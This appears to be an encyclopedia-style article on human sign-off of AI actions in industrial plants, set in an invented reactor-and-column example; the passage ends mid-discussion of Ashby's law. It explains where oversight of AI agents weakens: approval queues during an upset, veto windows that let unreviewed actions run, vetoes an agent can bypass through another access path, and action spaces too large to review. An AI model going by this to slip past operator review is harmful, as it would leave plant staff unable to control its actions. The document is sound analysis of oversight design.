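# Human approval of AI control actions in industrial plants

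## How plants are controlled and who signs off changes

Human approval of AI control actions in industrial plants means that a person can refuse a change to the running process that an AI system proposes or is about to make. The plant might be a refinery, a waterworks or a paper mill, and the change might be a new target temperature, a command to start a pump, or a revision to part of the program that runs the equipment. Operators and engineers signed off changes like these long before AI, and the newer arrangements mostly use the same procedures. How much protection a sign-off provides depends a good deal on what the plant does when nobody is approving changes.

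### Control loops and controllers

The basic unit of plant automation is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in a 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction, the process responds, and the sensor measures the response. A household thermostat works the same way, with one sensor and one switch.

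One control loop can also drive another. A temperature controller, for example, may calculate how much steam the vessel needs and pass that figure, as a setpoint, to a faster loop that moves the steam valve. Engineers call this a cascade. Changing the first loop's setpoint therefore also changes the setpoints of the loops it drives.

In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a program, called control logic, to turn sensor readings into commands. The PLC runs this program in a repeating cycle called the scan. Rockwell Automation's manual *Execution rules* lists eight steps, of which the essential ones are to read the inputs, execute the program, update the outputs and wait for the next cycle. According to *Inside a PLC*, a guide from the components distributor Rapid Online, the program works on a stored copy of the inputs and a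 scan typically takes a few milliseconds. Refineries and chemical plants usually link many controllers under supervisory computers, an arrangement called a distributed control system.

At ten milliseconds a scan, a PLC updates its outputs 100 times a second, or more than eight million times a day. People approve the targets, the occasional direct command, and the program, but they have never approved each output individually. NIST's guide gives the reason, which is that people may be unable to meet a process's demands for speed and regularity reliably. The guide also calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. Plants meet both needs by having people supervise the control loop while the PLC runs it.

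Operators work at the human-machine interface, a bank of screens showing live readings, trends and alarms, where they enter setpoints and start or stop equipment. Engineers typically load programs into the PLC from a separate computer, the engineering workstation. What an AI system can do therefore depends on where it connects. It can change setpoints and start pumps with an operator's permissions, but it needs an engineer's permissions to rewrite the control logic.

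The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had created more and more jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. It also noted that in process plants, minutes or hours may pass before an action takes full effect. This delay gives operators time to think, which pilots and drivers often lack, but it also means that a screen that shows no problems one minute after a change is poor evidence that the change was good.

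### Interlocks and the safety system

An interlock is one of two kinds of protection that operate without anybody's approval. It is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action when a condition is met. For example, an interlock can prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. It applies equally to commands from an AI system and from an operator, as long as the command passes through the controller where the interlock sits and nobody has removed the interlock from its program.

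A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, logic and valves or switches that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. This is called a "trip". NIST describes the traditional design as physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls does not disable the protection. Some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device. Operators who plan to rely on the safety system to protect against unsafe AI actions need to know which design they have, because the protection is weaker if the safety system shares a network with the AI system.

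Even a fully independent safety system protects only against the events its designers identified beforehand. A spoiled batch, a pump that wears out in a month, or a week of wasted steam will not cross any of its thresholds.

### An example plant

The examples that follow use a small invented plant. A heated reactor turns a liquid feed into a mixture of products. A discharge pump, with a standby pump beside it, sends the mixture to a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling point. Vapor rises to the top, where a condenser turns it back into liquid and a drum collects it. Part of that liquid, the reflux, returns to the column to improve the separation. A reboiler heats the column from below. The operator can change ten setpoints.

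| Setpoint | What the controller moves to hold it |
|---|---|
| Reactor feed flow | Feed valve |
| Reactor temperature | Steam to the reactor's heating jacket |
| Reactor pressure | Vent valve |
| Reactor level | Outlet valve toward the column |
| Column feed temperature | Steam to a preheater |
| Column pressure | Cooling water to the condenser |
| Reflux flow | Reflux valve |
| Temperature low in the column | Steam to the reboiler |
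| Reflux drum level | Top product valve |
| Column base level | Bottom product valve |

The reactor normally runs at 150 °C and 60 percent full. An alarm sounds at 80 percent. At 90 percent, the safety instrumented system shuts off the feed using its own level sensor and valve, which is called the high-level trip.

Suppose the operator raises the reactor level setpoint from 60 to 70 percent. The controller closes the outlet valve slightly until the level has risen. Meanwhile the column receives less feed, so the controller at its base cuts back the bottom product, and the reboiler needs less steam. The margin below the trip shrinks from 30 points to 20 and stays there. These are all normal effects of changing one setpoint.

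### Setpoints, commands and logic

Actions on a plant differ in what they alter, and the difference decides how much a reviewer has to think about.

A setpoint change alters the target of a control loop but not its logic. When an operator raises a reactor's temperature setpoint from 150 to 154 °C, the loop works toward the new temperature in the same way. The operator can restore the old setpoint in seconds, but the process takes longer to follow, and restoring it does not change the product made in the meantime.

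An equipment command, such as "start the standby pump", changes the state of a machine. The control loops around the machine then adjust. In this case, the extra pumping tends to lower the reactor level, and the level controller closes the outlet valve to compensate. Whether such a command is safe often depends on conditions at the time. Starting the pump is normally harmless, but it damages the pump if a fitter has left it dry.

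A change to control logic alters how the plant will respond to conditions that have not arisen yet. Suppose the PLC starts the standby pump automatically when discharge pressure has been low for two seconds, and an engineer lengthens the delay to twenty seconds to avoid needless starts. After the download, the operator's screen looks the same, and a reviewer who approved the edit by watching the plant for an hour would have learned almost nothing about its effect. When the main pump fails weeks later, the flow out of the reactor stops for eighteen seconds longer than it would have before the change.

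On many systems, people change a two-second delay in the control logic by typing a number into a box, just as they would change a setpoint, so the two kinds of change can be confused. The same is true of alarm thresholds, controller tuning and the limits on what an operator may enter. Changing any of these alters how the plant responds later, so they should be treated as logic changes, however they are entered.

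### Sign-offs before AI

The least demanding form of sign-off is operator confirmation. When an operator selects the standby pump and presses start, a box appears with options to confirm or cancel. This catches slips, such as selecting the wrong pump or misplacing a decimal point. It wasn't meant to catch bad decisions, because the person confirming the action has just chosen it and knows the reason for it. When an AI system proposes the action, the box can look identical, but the operator also has to work out the reason.

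For riskier steps, plants have a second person check the action before it goes ahead. For example, a supervisor reads back the new value, or a colleague verifies that the right valve is open. The check is useful when the second person looks for themselves, and adds little when they just approve the first person's conclusion.

The most demanding form of approval is management of change, the formal review that a plant requires before it alters equipment, limits or logic. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, imposes this duty. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) set up procedures to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or limiting their consequences. The text in force in August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management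 of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities or, with some exceptions, at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas in one place. It does not cover food factories without such inventories, oil and gas drilling, or remote sites that are normally unoccupied.

Where the rule applies, employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, those procedures must address five matters:

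- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- the authorization it requires

Workers whose jobs the change affects must be told about it and trained in it before the affected part of the process starts up. If the change makes the plant's safety information or operating procedures out of date, the employer must update them. A modification big enough to alter the safety information also requires a separate review before startup.

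The regulation lets the employer choose who signs. It is mainly concerned with what must be considered before the signature. The first item on its list requires more than approval, because somebody must be able to state why the change should work.

The one exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which means a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a failed valve for another of the same specification clearly qualifies. A program that an AI system has rewritten, supposedly to do the same thing, would qualify only if the plant had a specification of the old program precise enough to test the new one against, and many plants would struggle to produce such a specification.

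The management-of-change paragraph does not mention setpoints or software, but the Code of Federal Regulations elsewhere classifies controls, including alarms and interlocks, as process equipment, so editing an interlock requires a management-of-change review. Employers must also record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and the consequences of going outside them. In ordinary practice, an operator can move a setpoint within the recorded limits without a review, but changing the limits requires one. If the example plant's reactor has a recorded upper limit of 160 °C, one operator can raise the setpoint from 150 to 154 °C in a few seconds, but raising the limit to 165 °C requires a review.

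### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

Automation researchers developed a vocabulary for sharing decisions between people and computers well before anyone proposed AI agents for refineries. Much of it comes from work on remotely operated submarines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything and ignoring the person. The middle levels matter most for approval. At level five, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to stop the action before it runs.

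Level five is per-action approval, in which a person accepts or refuses each proposed action before it runs. The aviation literature calls this management by consent. Level six is the veto window, which guarantees the person an interval to object before an action runs. It is one form of what the same literature calls management by exception, where the automation can start actions on its own and the person steps in to object. Some other systems of that type act at once and leave the person to reverse the result.

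Per-action approval and a veto window are one step apart on the scale, but they have opposite results when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose an AI system in the example plant proposes the move from 150 to 154 °C while the operator is on the telephone. Under per-action approval the reactor stays at 150 °C, while with a five-minute veto window it goes to 154 °C. Per-action approval seems safer in this case, but a veto window is safer if the AI proposes cutting the feed because the reactor level is climbing. The veto window would let the cut go ahead, whereas per-action approval would let the level keep rising, perhaps to the trip at 90 percent. No default is safe for every action, so a plant has to choose one for each action, or at least for each type of action.

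Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by applying it separately to four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then rate high on analysis and low on execution, like an assistant that predicts trouble and leaves the response to the operator. They also argued that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. An operator who used to choose setpoints and now approves them has a different job and can fail at it in different ways.

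*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. They leaned more toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. In the same survey, 78.2 percent of the pilots reported having been surprised by their automation.

These are stated preferences from another trade, and they do not establish which arrangement is safer. But the same conditions occur in a control room, and they conflict during a plant upset. Decisions are then critical, which on the pilots' reasoning argues for consent, but the operator is also overloaded and short of time, which argues against it. A rule that requires consent for every important action will therefore lead to most requests arriving when the operator is least able to consider them.

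### Where AI stands in plants in 2026

Most AI in plants still advises. In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026), two engineers at an automation firm, place most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, where agents monitor conditions, flag anomalies and leave the decision to a person. ("OT" is operational technology, meaning computers that act on physical equipment.) In their typical case, an agent finds that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has run rather than on the calendar, and suggests a new maintenance schedule. In the next phase, they expect plants to test agents' recommendations, and even candidate control logic, on simulated copies of the plant before using them on the real one. They consider agents that update control logic in real time with no human involved a longer-term prospect. Even then, they expect human oversight to persist in hazardous settings,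 because models that are reliable in normal operation can break down at physical extremes.

TechTarget, a technology publisher, similarly reports that industrial agents at present mostly coordinate work: which technician to send, which part to order, and when a person should look at something. Production use is limited, partly because companies cannot yet prove that the agents are reliable.

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, a commercial product of the advisory kind, runs on the company's distributed control system and warns operators of trouble ahead. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant's predictions came on average five to ten minutes before the alarm would have sounded. Five minutes is long enough for an operator to check a warning against the trends before acting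 on it. The average lead time does not show how often the warnings were false, which an operator would want to know just as much when deciding whether to trust the next one.

AI already adjusts the process directly at a few sites, including an Aramco gas plant, and suppliers are building products that could do the same more widely. Chemical Processing reported that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had announced agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions", starting with control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use. The companies said that plant staff would stay in control of critical decisions. An agent that only recommends actions leaves the operator's job largely unchanged, but before an agent can initiate them, somebody has to decide which actions are critical and what happens when the operator does not answer.

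AI use in plants may also extend beyond formal products. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often with no company policy on how those tools may interact with critical systems. An engineer who pastes AI-written logic into the engineering workstation has brought AI into the control of the plant, even if the company has no AI deployments on record.

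## What changes when the system executes instead of drafting

An AI system drafts when a person has to start any plant change it proposes, and executes when it starts the change itself, even if it needs permission first. For example, an assistant that writes a pump-start routine for an engineer to load is drafting, while an agent that sends setpoints to a controller is executing, even if an operator has to press "approve" before each one goes out.

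Some systems are hard to classify as drafting or executing. A copilot that writes a program and loads it onto the PLC when the engineer clicks a button is drafting, because the engineer starts the load. But approving an executing agent's action also takes one click, so the only difference is who chooses the timing. Engineers who start a deployment have usually finished looking at the code, whereas an approval request can arrive while they are busy with something else. One-click deployment is still close enough to execution to need most of the same precautions.

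A system is still drafting when the operator always follows its advice, because the operator enters each setpoint and could refuse the next one. But the plant behaves almost exactly as it would if the system entered the setpoints itself. A year of perfect agreement may mean that the advice was good or that the operator stopped checking it, and the record of setpoints looks the same either way.

A controller may also change itself. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes software that cooled two sites by choosing new settings every five minutes, using a predictive model that it retrained every day on all the data so far. Sending those settings to the equipment is execution. The retraining is a logic change, because it changes which settings the software will choose when the same conditions return, so approval of one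 day's controller does not cover the next day's. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) similarly distinguishes deciding under the rules in force from changing those rules. An agent that can edit its own setpoint limits has power over the rules, even if it never sends a setpoint outside those limits.

### Drafting a logic change

Suppose an AI assistant proposes lengthening the standby pump's delay from two seconds to twenty. The assistant generates the code, then an engineer reads, compiles and tests it before downloading it to the PLC.

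Checking a generated control diagram can take much longer than generating it. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) present a tool from the automation supplier ABB that turns written plant descriptions into control diagrams. They estimate that an engineer needs a median of 42.8 minutes, with a range from 19 to 115, to check that one diagram does what the description requires. They also report that the tool saves 94 to 96 percent of the labor, but this figure excludes checking, which hand-drawn diagrams also need. When checking is included for both methods, the saving falls to between 63 and 72 percent, and checking makes up about 90 percent of the remaining human work, so a company that wants to save more will first look to reduce checking time.

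Compiling catches a narrower class of mistakes. It shows that the program is well formed and fits the rest of the project, but a program that waits twenty seconds when it should wait two will still compile. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often programs compiled with how correctly they behaved on 65 programming tasks, using a tool that the robot maker KUKA has built into its engineering software. With a review against the specification and a compile check, 83.1 percent of the programs compiled, but they scored only 43.7 out of 100 for correct behavior. When the tool also ran each program and used the results to repair it, the behavior score rose to 54.1, while the share that compiled rose only to 84.6 percent.

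In one of those tasks, from a coking refinery, running the program revealed an error. The logic had to set a controller to one fixed value if a flow sensor failed and to another if the flow was low. The generated program used the same value for both, so when the tool simulated a low flow, the output was 2,500 instead of 500.

The pump delay needs the same kind of test. Suppose the example reactor holds 30 cubic meters and takes in 2 cubic meters of feed a minute. If the main pump fails, the longer delay lets in another 0.6 cubic meters before the standby starts, which raises the level by two percentage points. A test that starts from the normal level of 60 percent will pass, so an engineer has to think of testing from a higher level. At 88 percent, the longer delay causes a high-level trip that the shorter one would have avoided.

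In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written programs on simulated factory equipment that responds to each command and returns new sensor readings. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within its specification, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The programs came from several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-5.5's programs succeeded in 84 percent of easy cases but only 25 percent of hard ones, where separate jobs shared equipment. Even among GPT-5.5's programs that had passed a check of their format and input and output connections, 37 percent of cases ended in failure or a safety-rule violation.

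That preliminary check was weaker than a full compile, and Kim and colleagues did not compare their simulator with physical equipment. The tasks also came from motion control and material handling, so the percentages should not be applied to a refinery. The gripper's problem can still occur there, since a valve can also take longer to close than a program allows.

Tests can repeat the code's mistakes. One program in the same study passed all the checks that its own workflow had generated, then got stuck handing a workpiece to a receiver. This happened because both the program and the checks required the receiver to confirm receipt before the gripper let go. An assistant that wrongly assumes the reactor can tolerate twenty seconds without a pump may also write a test that allows twenty seconds. Someone else, or a separate tool working from the plant's requirements, has to supply the expected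 result.

The download is the last chance to stop the change. KUKA's tool cancels every earlier check if anyone edits the code, and it compares the file for delivery with the version that last compiled. The code still goes through plant tests and engineer-led commissioning afterwards. Tu and colleagues report that the tool cut development time by an average of 45 percent on internal projects without removing these steps.

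### Two ways to keep the engineer involved

In October 2026, two researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, a German research institute, described a copilot that stops just short of executing. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, divide what it can do into four levels:

1. giving advice in text
2. generating code
3. compiling the code
4. deploying it to the PLC

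The engineer has to request or trigger each step the copilot takes beyond giving advice. The copilot uses the plant's signal lists, labels and existing programs, which help it write code that fits the plant.

Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated it on one sorting machine, which pushes metal discs of different colors off a conveyor belt into boxes. In their example conversation, the engineer asks for a sequence of discs, compiles the code, asks whether a black disc can also receive an insert, compiles again and deploys. The conversation includes no test of the program between the successful compile and the machine running it. Skipping that test is tolerable when the most likely error is a disc in the wrong box, but in the example plant, testing is the step most likely to expose the pump problem.

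The researchers also had to explain the machine's layout to the copilot, because the signal lists did not show where the discs were or which way they moved. They have not yet evaluated the copilot quantitatively, and they acknowledge that code can compile without working. Their demonstration shows that the four levels can operate on real hardware, but not how often an engineer using them would catch an error.

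Spec2Control works through a whole document in a batch and consults the engineer when it has low confidence, for example about which control strategy a passage describes. This takes less of the engineer's time than triggering every step, but it relies on the software to identify doubtful cases. In ABB's tests, it processed 65 sections of text without human intervention. The resulting diagrams had 98.6 percent of the main connections right, but two sections contained connection errors, and 5 of 173 alarm settings were wrong. Consulting the engineer at low confidence does not catch errors that the software makes with high confidence, so the engineer still has to review the finished diagram before deploying it.

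### The same change when the system executes

Suppose an agent with an engineer's permissions detects the needless pump starts by itself. It writes the edit, compiles it, runs a test and asks the operator: "Increase standby pump delay from 2 to 20 seconds to avoid unnecessary starts?" A single click from the operator puts the new delay in the PLC.

The software may run every check that the engineer would have run, but without the pauses between checks when a person could notice a problem that no check covered. An engineer might remember while reading the code that the reactor often runs high on Fridays, or see while loading it that a colleague is working on the same pump. Per-action approval keeps one such pause, but none remain if the agent can act without approval.

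Approving an action also differs from approving drafted code, which stays the same while somebody reads it. The effect of an action depends on the state of the plant when the action runs. At nine o'clock, an operator may approve starting the standby pump, which is ready, but the command may run at ten past, after a fitter has drained the pump. The approval therefore needs a time limit, or the system has to check the pump again before starting it.

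Timing matters more for actions that respond to a developing problem than for the pump delay, which could wait until Monday. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a work on automation in software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review would take longer than the time available, per-action approval is not an option. The comparison applies equally in a control room, where the process sets the time available.

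Execution can also multiply the number of decisions. An engineer might load a few programs in a week, but a system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. In the software that Luo and colleagues tested, each decision covered 12 settings, so someone reviewing every decision at that rate would have to check 3,456 values a day.

Finally, an engineer can delete a bad draft without affecting the plant, but an executed action may be slow or impossible to undo, whether or not someone approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. In the example plant, an operator can quickly restore the two-second delay, but cannot recover the production lost if the main pump has failed and the reactor has tripped in the meantime.

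### Google's data centers

Google's data center cooling system went from recommending settings to applying them within about two years because of the operators' workload. In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed software that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and put into effect. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the software, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But they found that acting on the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

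The new version took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and applied its chosen settings directly. Several checks replaced the operators' vetting. The software discarded actions whose results it could not predict confidently and checked the rest against safety constraints that the operators had defined. The local control system checked the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them. Operators could end AI control at any time and return the plant to its conventional rules.

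These checks can stop a forbidden action, but they do not assess whether a permitted action is sensible. An operator vetting a recommendation could at least consider that. Gamble and Gao do not report how many recommendations the operators had refused, so it is unclear how much protection the vetting had provided.

Direct control saved about 30 percent of cooling energy on average, up from 12 percent at launch. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40 percent under the earlier system. This difference does not show that human approval produced better results, because Google had deliberately kept the executing system within a narrower operating range. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) also warns that reported cooling savings are not always directly comparable.

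The next tests were at the two sites Luo and colleagues studied, a university campus and a mixed-use building. The software and the conventional controls ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and the sites used 9 and 13 percent less energy under the software. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

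The trials also showed that a person's judgment is hard to replace with rules. Building managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every constraint in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on the software's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and some combinations left no permitted action. A plant that moves to approved limits (bounds that somebody signs in advance) would likely have similar trouble, and the consequences would probably be worse than an uncomfortable office.

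### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that supplied the system, announced that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses a liquid solvent, amine, to strip corrosive gases from natural gas, and steam to clean the solvent for reuse.

Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the company then introduced the agents to the plant one subsection at a time. The agents work through the existing control system, which keeps the plant's safety functions and interlocks in place.

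Here, engineers inspect the controller instead of each action, by examining how the agent behaves in simulation before letting it act. Yokogawa does not mention operators approving individual moves. Protection therefore depends on how well the simulator represents the plant. Yokogawa says the agents can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but the simulator offers the least assurance in those situations.

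The supplier reported 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less power use and far fewer manual interventions, based on an evaluation that was still under way. Fewer interventions may mean that the process is running more steadily, but they also give operators fewer occasions to look closely at what the agents are doing.

### Where the agencies want people to intervene

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance on AI in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance distinguishes passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. It suggests putting passive systems' recommendations through the plant's existing change management process.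 That process suits a proposal to alter the pump delay but would be excessive for advice to raise a temperature by four degrees within recorded limits.

The agencies advise caution with active systems, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Where AI is updating control logic, CISA and its partners recommend using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or state changes to create points at which a person intervenes. They do not specify values, but the example plant could use all three:

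- **Threshold:** the agent stops and asks if the reactor level passes 75 percent.
- **Alternative sensor:** it stops if a second level sensor disagrees with the first by more than three points.
- **State change:** it asks before continuing when the plant moves from normal running to shutdown.

Asking the operator only about unusual conditions is more practical than asking about everything, because the operator can concentrate on them. The agencies don't specify what the agent should do while it waits for an answer, but they do call for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control. A plant could use one when nobody replies, provided engineers have kept the old controls working.

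The guidance also recommends limiting active AI control without a human in the loop. At Fadhili and Google, the software acts between human decisions, so neither system would easily fit the recommendation if "in the loop" meant approving every action. Both fit better if the phrase includes operators who supervise and can take over, but many readers would assume it means more human control than that.

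### Veto windows and the approval queue

Suppose an upset in the example plant causes an agent to propose 1.5 actions a minute, and the operator can review one a minute. The queue grows by one proposal every two minutes. After 12 minutes, the agent has made 18 proposals, the operator has reviewed 12, and a new proposal must wait six minutes for review.

At that point both discharge pumps fail. The reactor is 60 percent full, with 12 cubic meters free, and the feed keeps coming in at 2 cubic meters a minute. The agent proposes cutting the feed, but the proposal goes to the back of the queue. By the time the operator reaches it, the reactor is full, unless the safety system has already shut off the feed.

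| Minutes since the upset began | Wait for a new proposal | What the reactor level does during that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 minutes | Rises from 60 to 80 percent, where the alarm sounds |
| 9 | 4.5 minutes | Rises from 60 to 90 percent, where the feed trips |
| 12 | 6 minutes | Rises from 60 to 100 percent if the trip fails |

With a veto window, the agent no longer depends on the operator answering, but the plant has to choose how long the window is. With a five-minute window, the agent would cut the feed half a minute after the high-level trip. A three-minute window would let it cut the feed in time, but from the sixth minute of the upset, proposals would run before the operator reached them. If the operator skipped the expired ones, about one action in three would run without anyone having looked at it, and the log would show only that nobody had objected.

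A useful window has to be longer than the queue and the review together, and shorter than the time the action can be delayed. For the feed cut at minute 12, the window would have to be longer than seven minutes and shorter than four and a half, which is impossible, so the feed cut should not be in the queue. The plant could let the agent make the cut immediately or, better, use an interlock that stops the feed when both pumps fail.

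A veto's scope matters as much as its timing. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* points out that a veto blocks an action only through the path it covers. If the operator refuses a change on the control-room screen, an agent with access to the engineering workstation may still be able to make the same change from there.

Plants can also shorten the queue by sending fewer proposals to the operator. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act physically, includes a mode that requires approval only in high-risk situations. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives irreversible operations and low confidence as typical reasons to stop and ask. If one proposal in three met such a test, the operator would receive one every two minutes and could keep up. Batch approval also reduces the number of requests, because one sign-off covers many actions.

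*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a system that brings in a person only when the software fails. A language model proposes an action, a simulator predicts the result, and a validator separate from the model accepts or rejects the action. After a rejection, the model tries again, up to a set number of times. If it finds no acceptable action, control passes to a cautious fallback program or a human operator. On a small laboratory rig with two heaters, the system kept the temperature about as steady as a conventional controller did. The handover would be harder in a full-sized plant, because the operator would receive only the problems the software had failed to solve and would have less time to solve them.

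With after-the-fact review, every action runs immediately and a person checks it later, so the queue delays corrections rather than actions. Twelve minutes into the same upset, a wrong setpoint would be in force for six minutes before the operator saw it. By then the agent would have taken about nine more actions, some in response to the mistake. Restoring the old setpoint could then make matters worse, so the operator would have to work out how the later actions depended on the wrong one.

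This kind of review works better for frequent, reversible changes in steady conditions. If an agent acts once every five minutes and each review takes one minute, the operator has plenty of time. But if a setpoint change takes two hours to have its full effect, the operator should check the agent's reasoning straight away and look at the process again two hours later.

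## Why a reviewer cannot inspect every possible action

Sending the operator fewer proposals leaves more time to review each one, but it doesn't let anyone check in advance everything the system might do. Some approvals depend on that check. A manager who approves an agent for unattended running accepts actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet. Even an operator who approves one action at a time has to consider what the agent could do next.

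The agent's action space consists of all the actions and sequences of actions it could take from the states the plant can be in. Its size depends on the available actions, the condition of the plant when each one runs, and the order in which they run.

Making a model easier to understand does not reduce the number of actions it can take. CERN (2014), the European particle physics laboratory, analyzed 600 lines of PLC code for equipment that switches on and off. An engineer could read the code in an afternoon, but its 60 inputs, memory and timers gave it about 10^218 potential states. A neural network that can only switch one fan on or off has just two actions, even though it is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its calculations.

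A large action space is also different from a long list of proposals. In the upset described earlier, 18 proposals in 12 minutes were too many for one operator, but a second operator could have kept the queue clear. Extra staff still could not inspect every possible action, because most possible actions never reach the queue.

### Counting the example plant

The example plant has ten setpoints. If each can take 20 values, there are 20^10 combinations, or about 10^13. A reviewer who checked one combination per second without stopping would need about 325,000 years.

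That figure doesn't account for the order in which an agent makes changes. An agent that moves one setpoint at a time has 190 possible moves, because each of the ten setpoints has 19 other values. There are about 36,000 sequences of two moves and nearly 7 million of three. Order can matter even with two commands. To switch discharge pumps, an agent should start the standby pump before stopping the main one. If it stops the main pump first, the flow out of the reactor stops until the standby starts.

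The figure also leaves out the PLC's memory. A control program stores on/off values from one scan to the next, for example to record that an alarm has sounded or that a startup step is complete. Fifty of these values have 2^50 possible combinations, or about 10^15. Many of the combinations can never occur, but somebody has to work out which ones. Two that look identical on the operator's screen can also lead to different responses.

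A setpoint change, like a command to start a pump, can be safe in one plant state and harmful in another. Suppose an agent raises the temperature setpoint for the lower part of a distillation column by two degrees. The reboiler produces more vapor, and the pressure controller opens the cooling water valve to condense it. This works if the valve was 60 percent open, but if it was already fully open on a hot afternoon, the column pressure rises.

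Two actions that are safe separately can also be harmful together. Suppose both discharge pumps fail and an operator needs two and a half minutes to get one running again. At the normal level of 60 percent and a feed of 2 cubic meters a minute, the reactor takes four and a half minutes to reach the high-level trip. Raising only the level setpoint to 70 percent cuts this to three minutes, and so does raising only the feed to 3 cubic meters a minute. Either change alone leaves the operator enough time, but with both, the reactor trips after two minutes. A reviewer who approved the changes on different days could have judged each one correctly by itself and still allowed a harmful combination.

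### Bainbridge's argument

Even if the agent proposes only one action, the operator needs some basis for judging it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants, argued that operators often lack one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The plant installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator.
2. When a decision can be fully specified, a computer makes it faster, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria.
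3. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
4. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.
5. But if the plant uses the computer because human judgment is inadequate for the task, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the two disagree.

Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

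The first premise is not true of every plant. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it as the system doing the job "more reliably, or cheaper". If a plant automates a task only to save labor, its operators may be able to judge the results, given enough time. Google's data center operators were in roughly this position, since they complained about the work the recommendations involved. The argument applies fully when a plant automates a task because people are too slow or too inaccurate.

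The second premise assumes written rules. A language model or a trained neural network usually has none, so the operator has even less to check its actions against than Bainbridge supposed.

The last step of Bainbridge's argument is the weakest, because judging an answer can be easier than finding one. An operator who could never work out which settings use the least steam can still see that a reactor level of 88 percent is two points below the trip. The argument shows that such an operator cannot tell whether the agent's choice is the best one, but the operator may still recognize a dangerous one. The difficult cases are actions that look reasonable but are wrong for a reason that only a detailed calculation would reveal.

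Bainbridge concluded that if people are to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. For an AI agent, that could mean changing one setpoint at a time and waiting for the process to settle, which would give up some of the savings that justified the agent. Bainbridge also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which is a reason to use their judgment before the plant is running, on questions such as which limits to set and which failures to test.

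### What requisite variety proves

People sometimes support the same pessimism with a theorem called the law of requisite variety. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The theorem can be shown with a table that has a row for each disturbance, a column for each reply available to the regulator, and the outcome in each cell. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of replies. For example, a regulator with two replies to 1,000 disturbances is left with at least 500 different outcomes.

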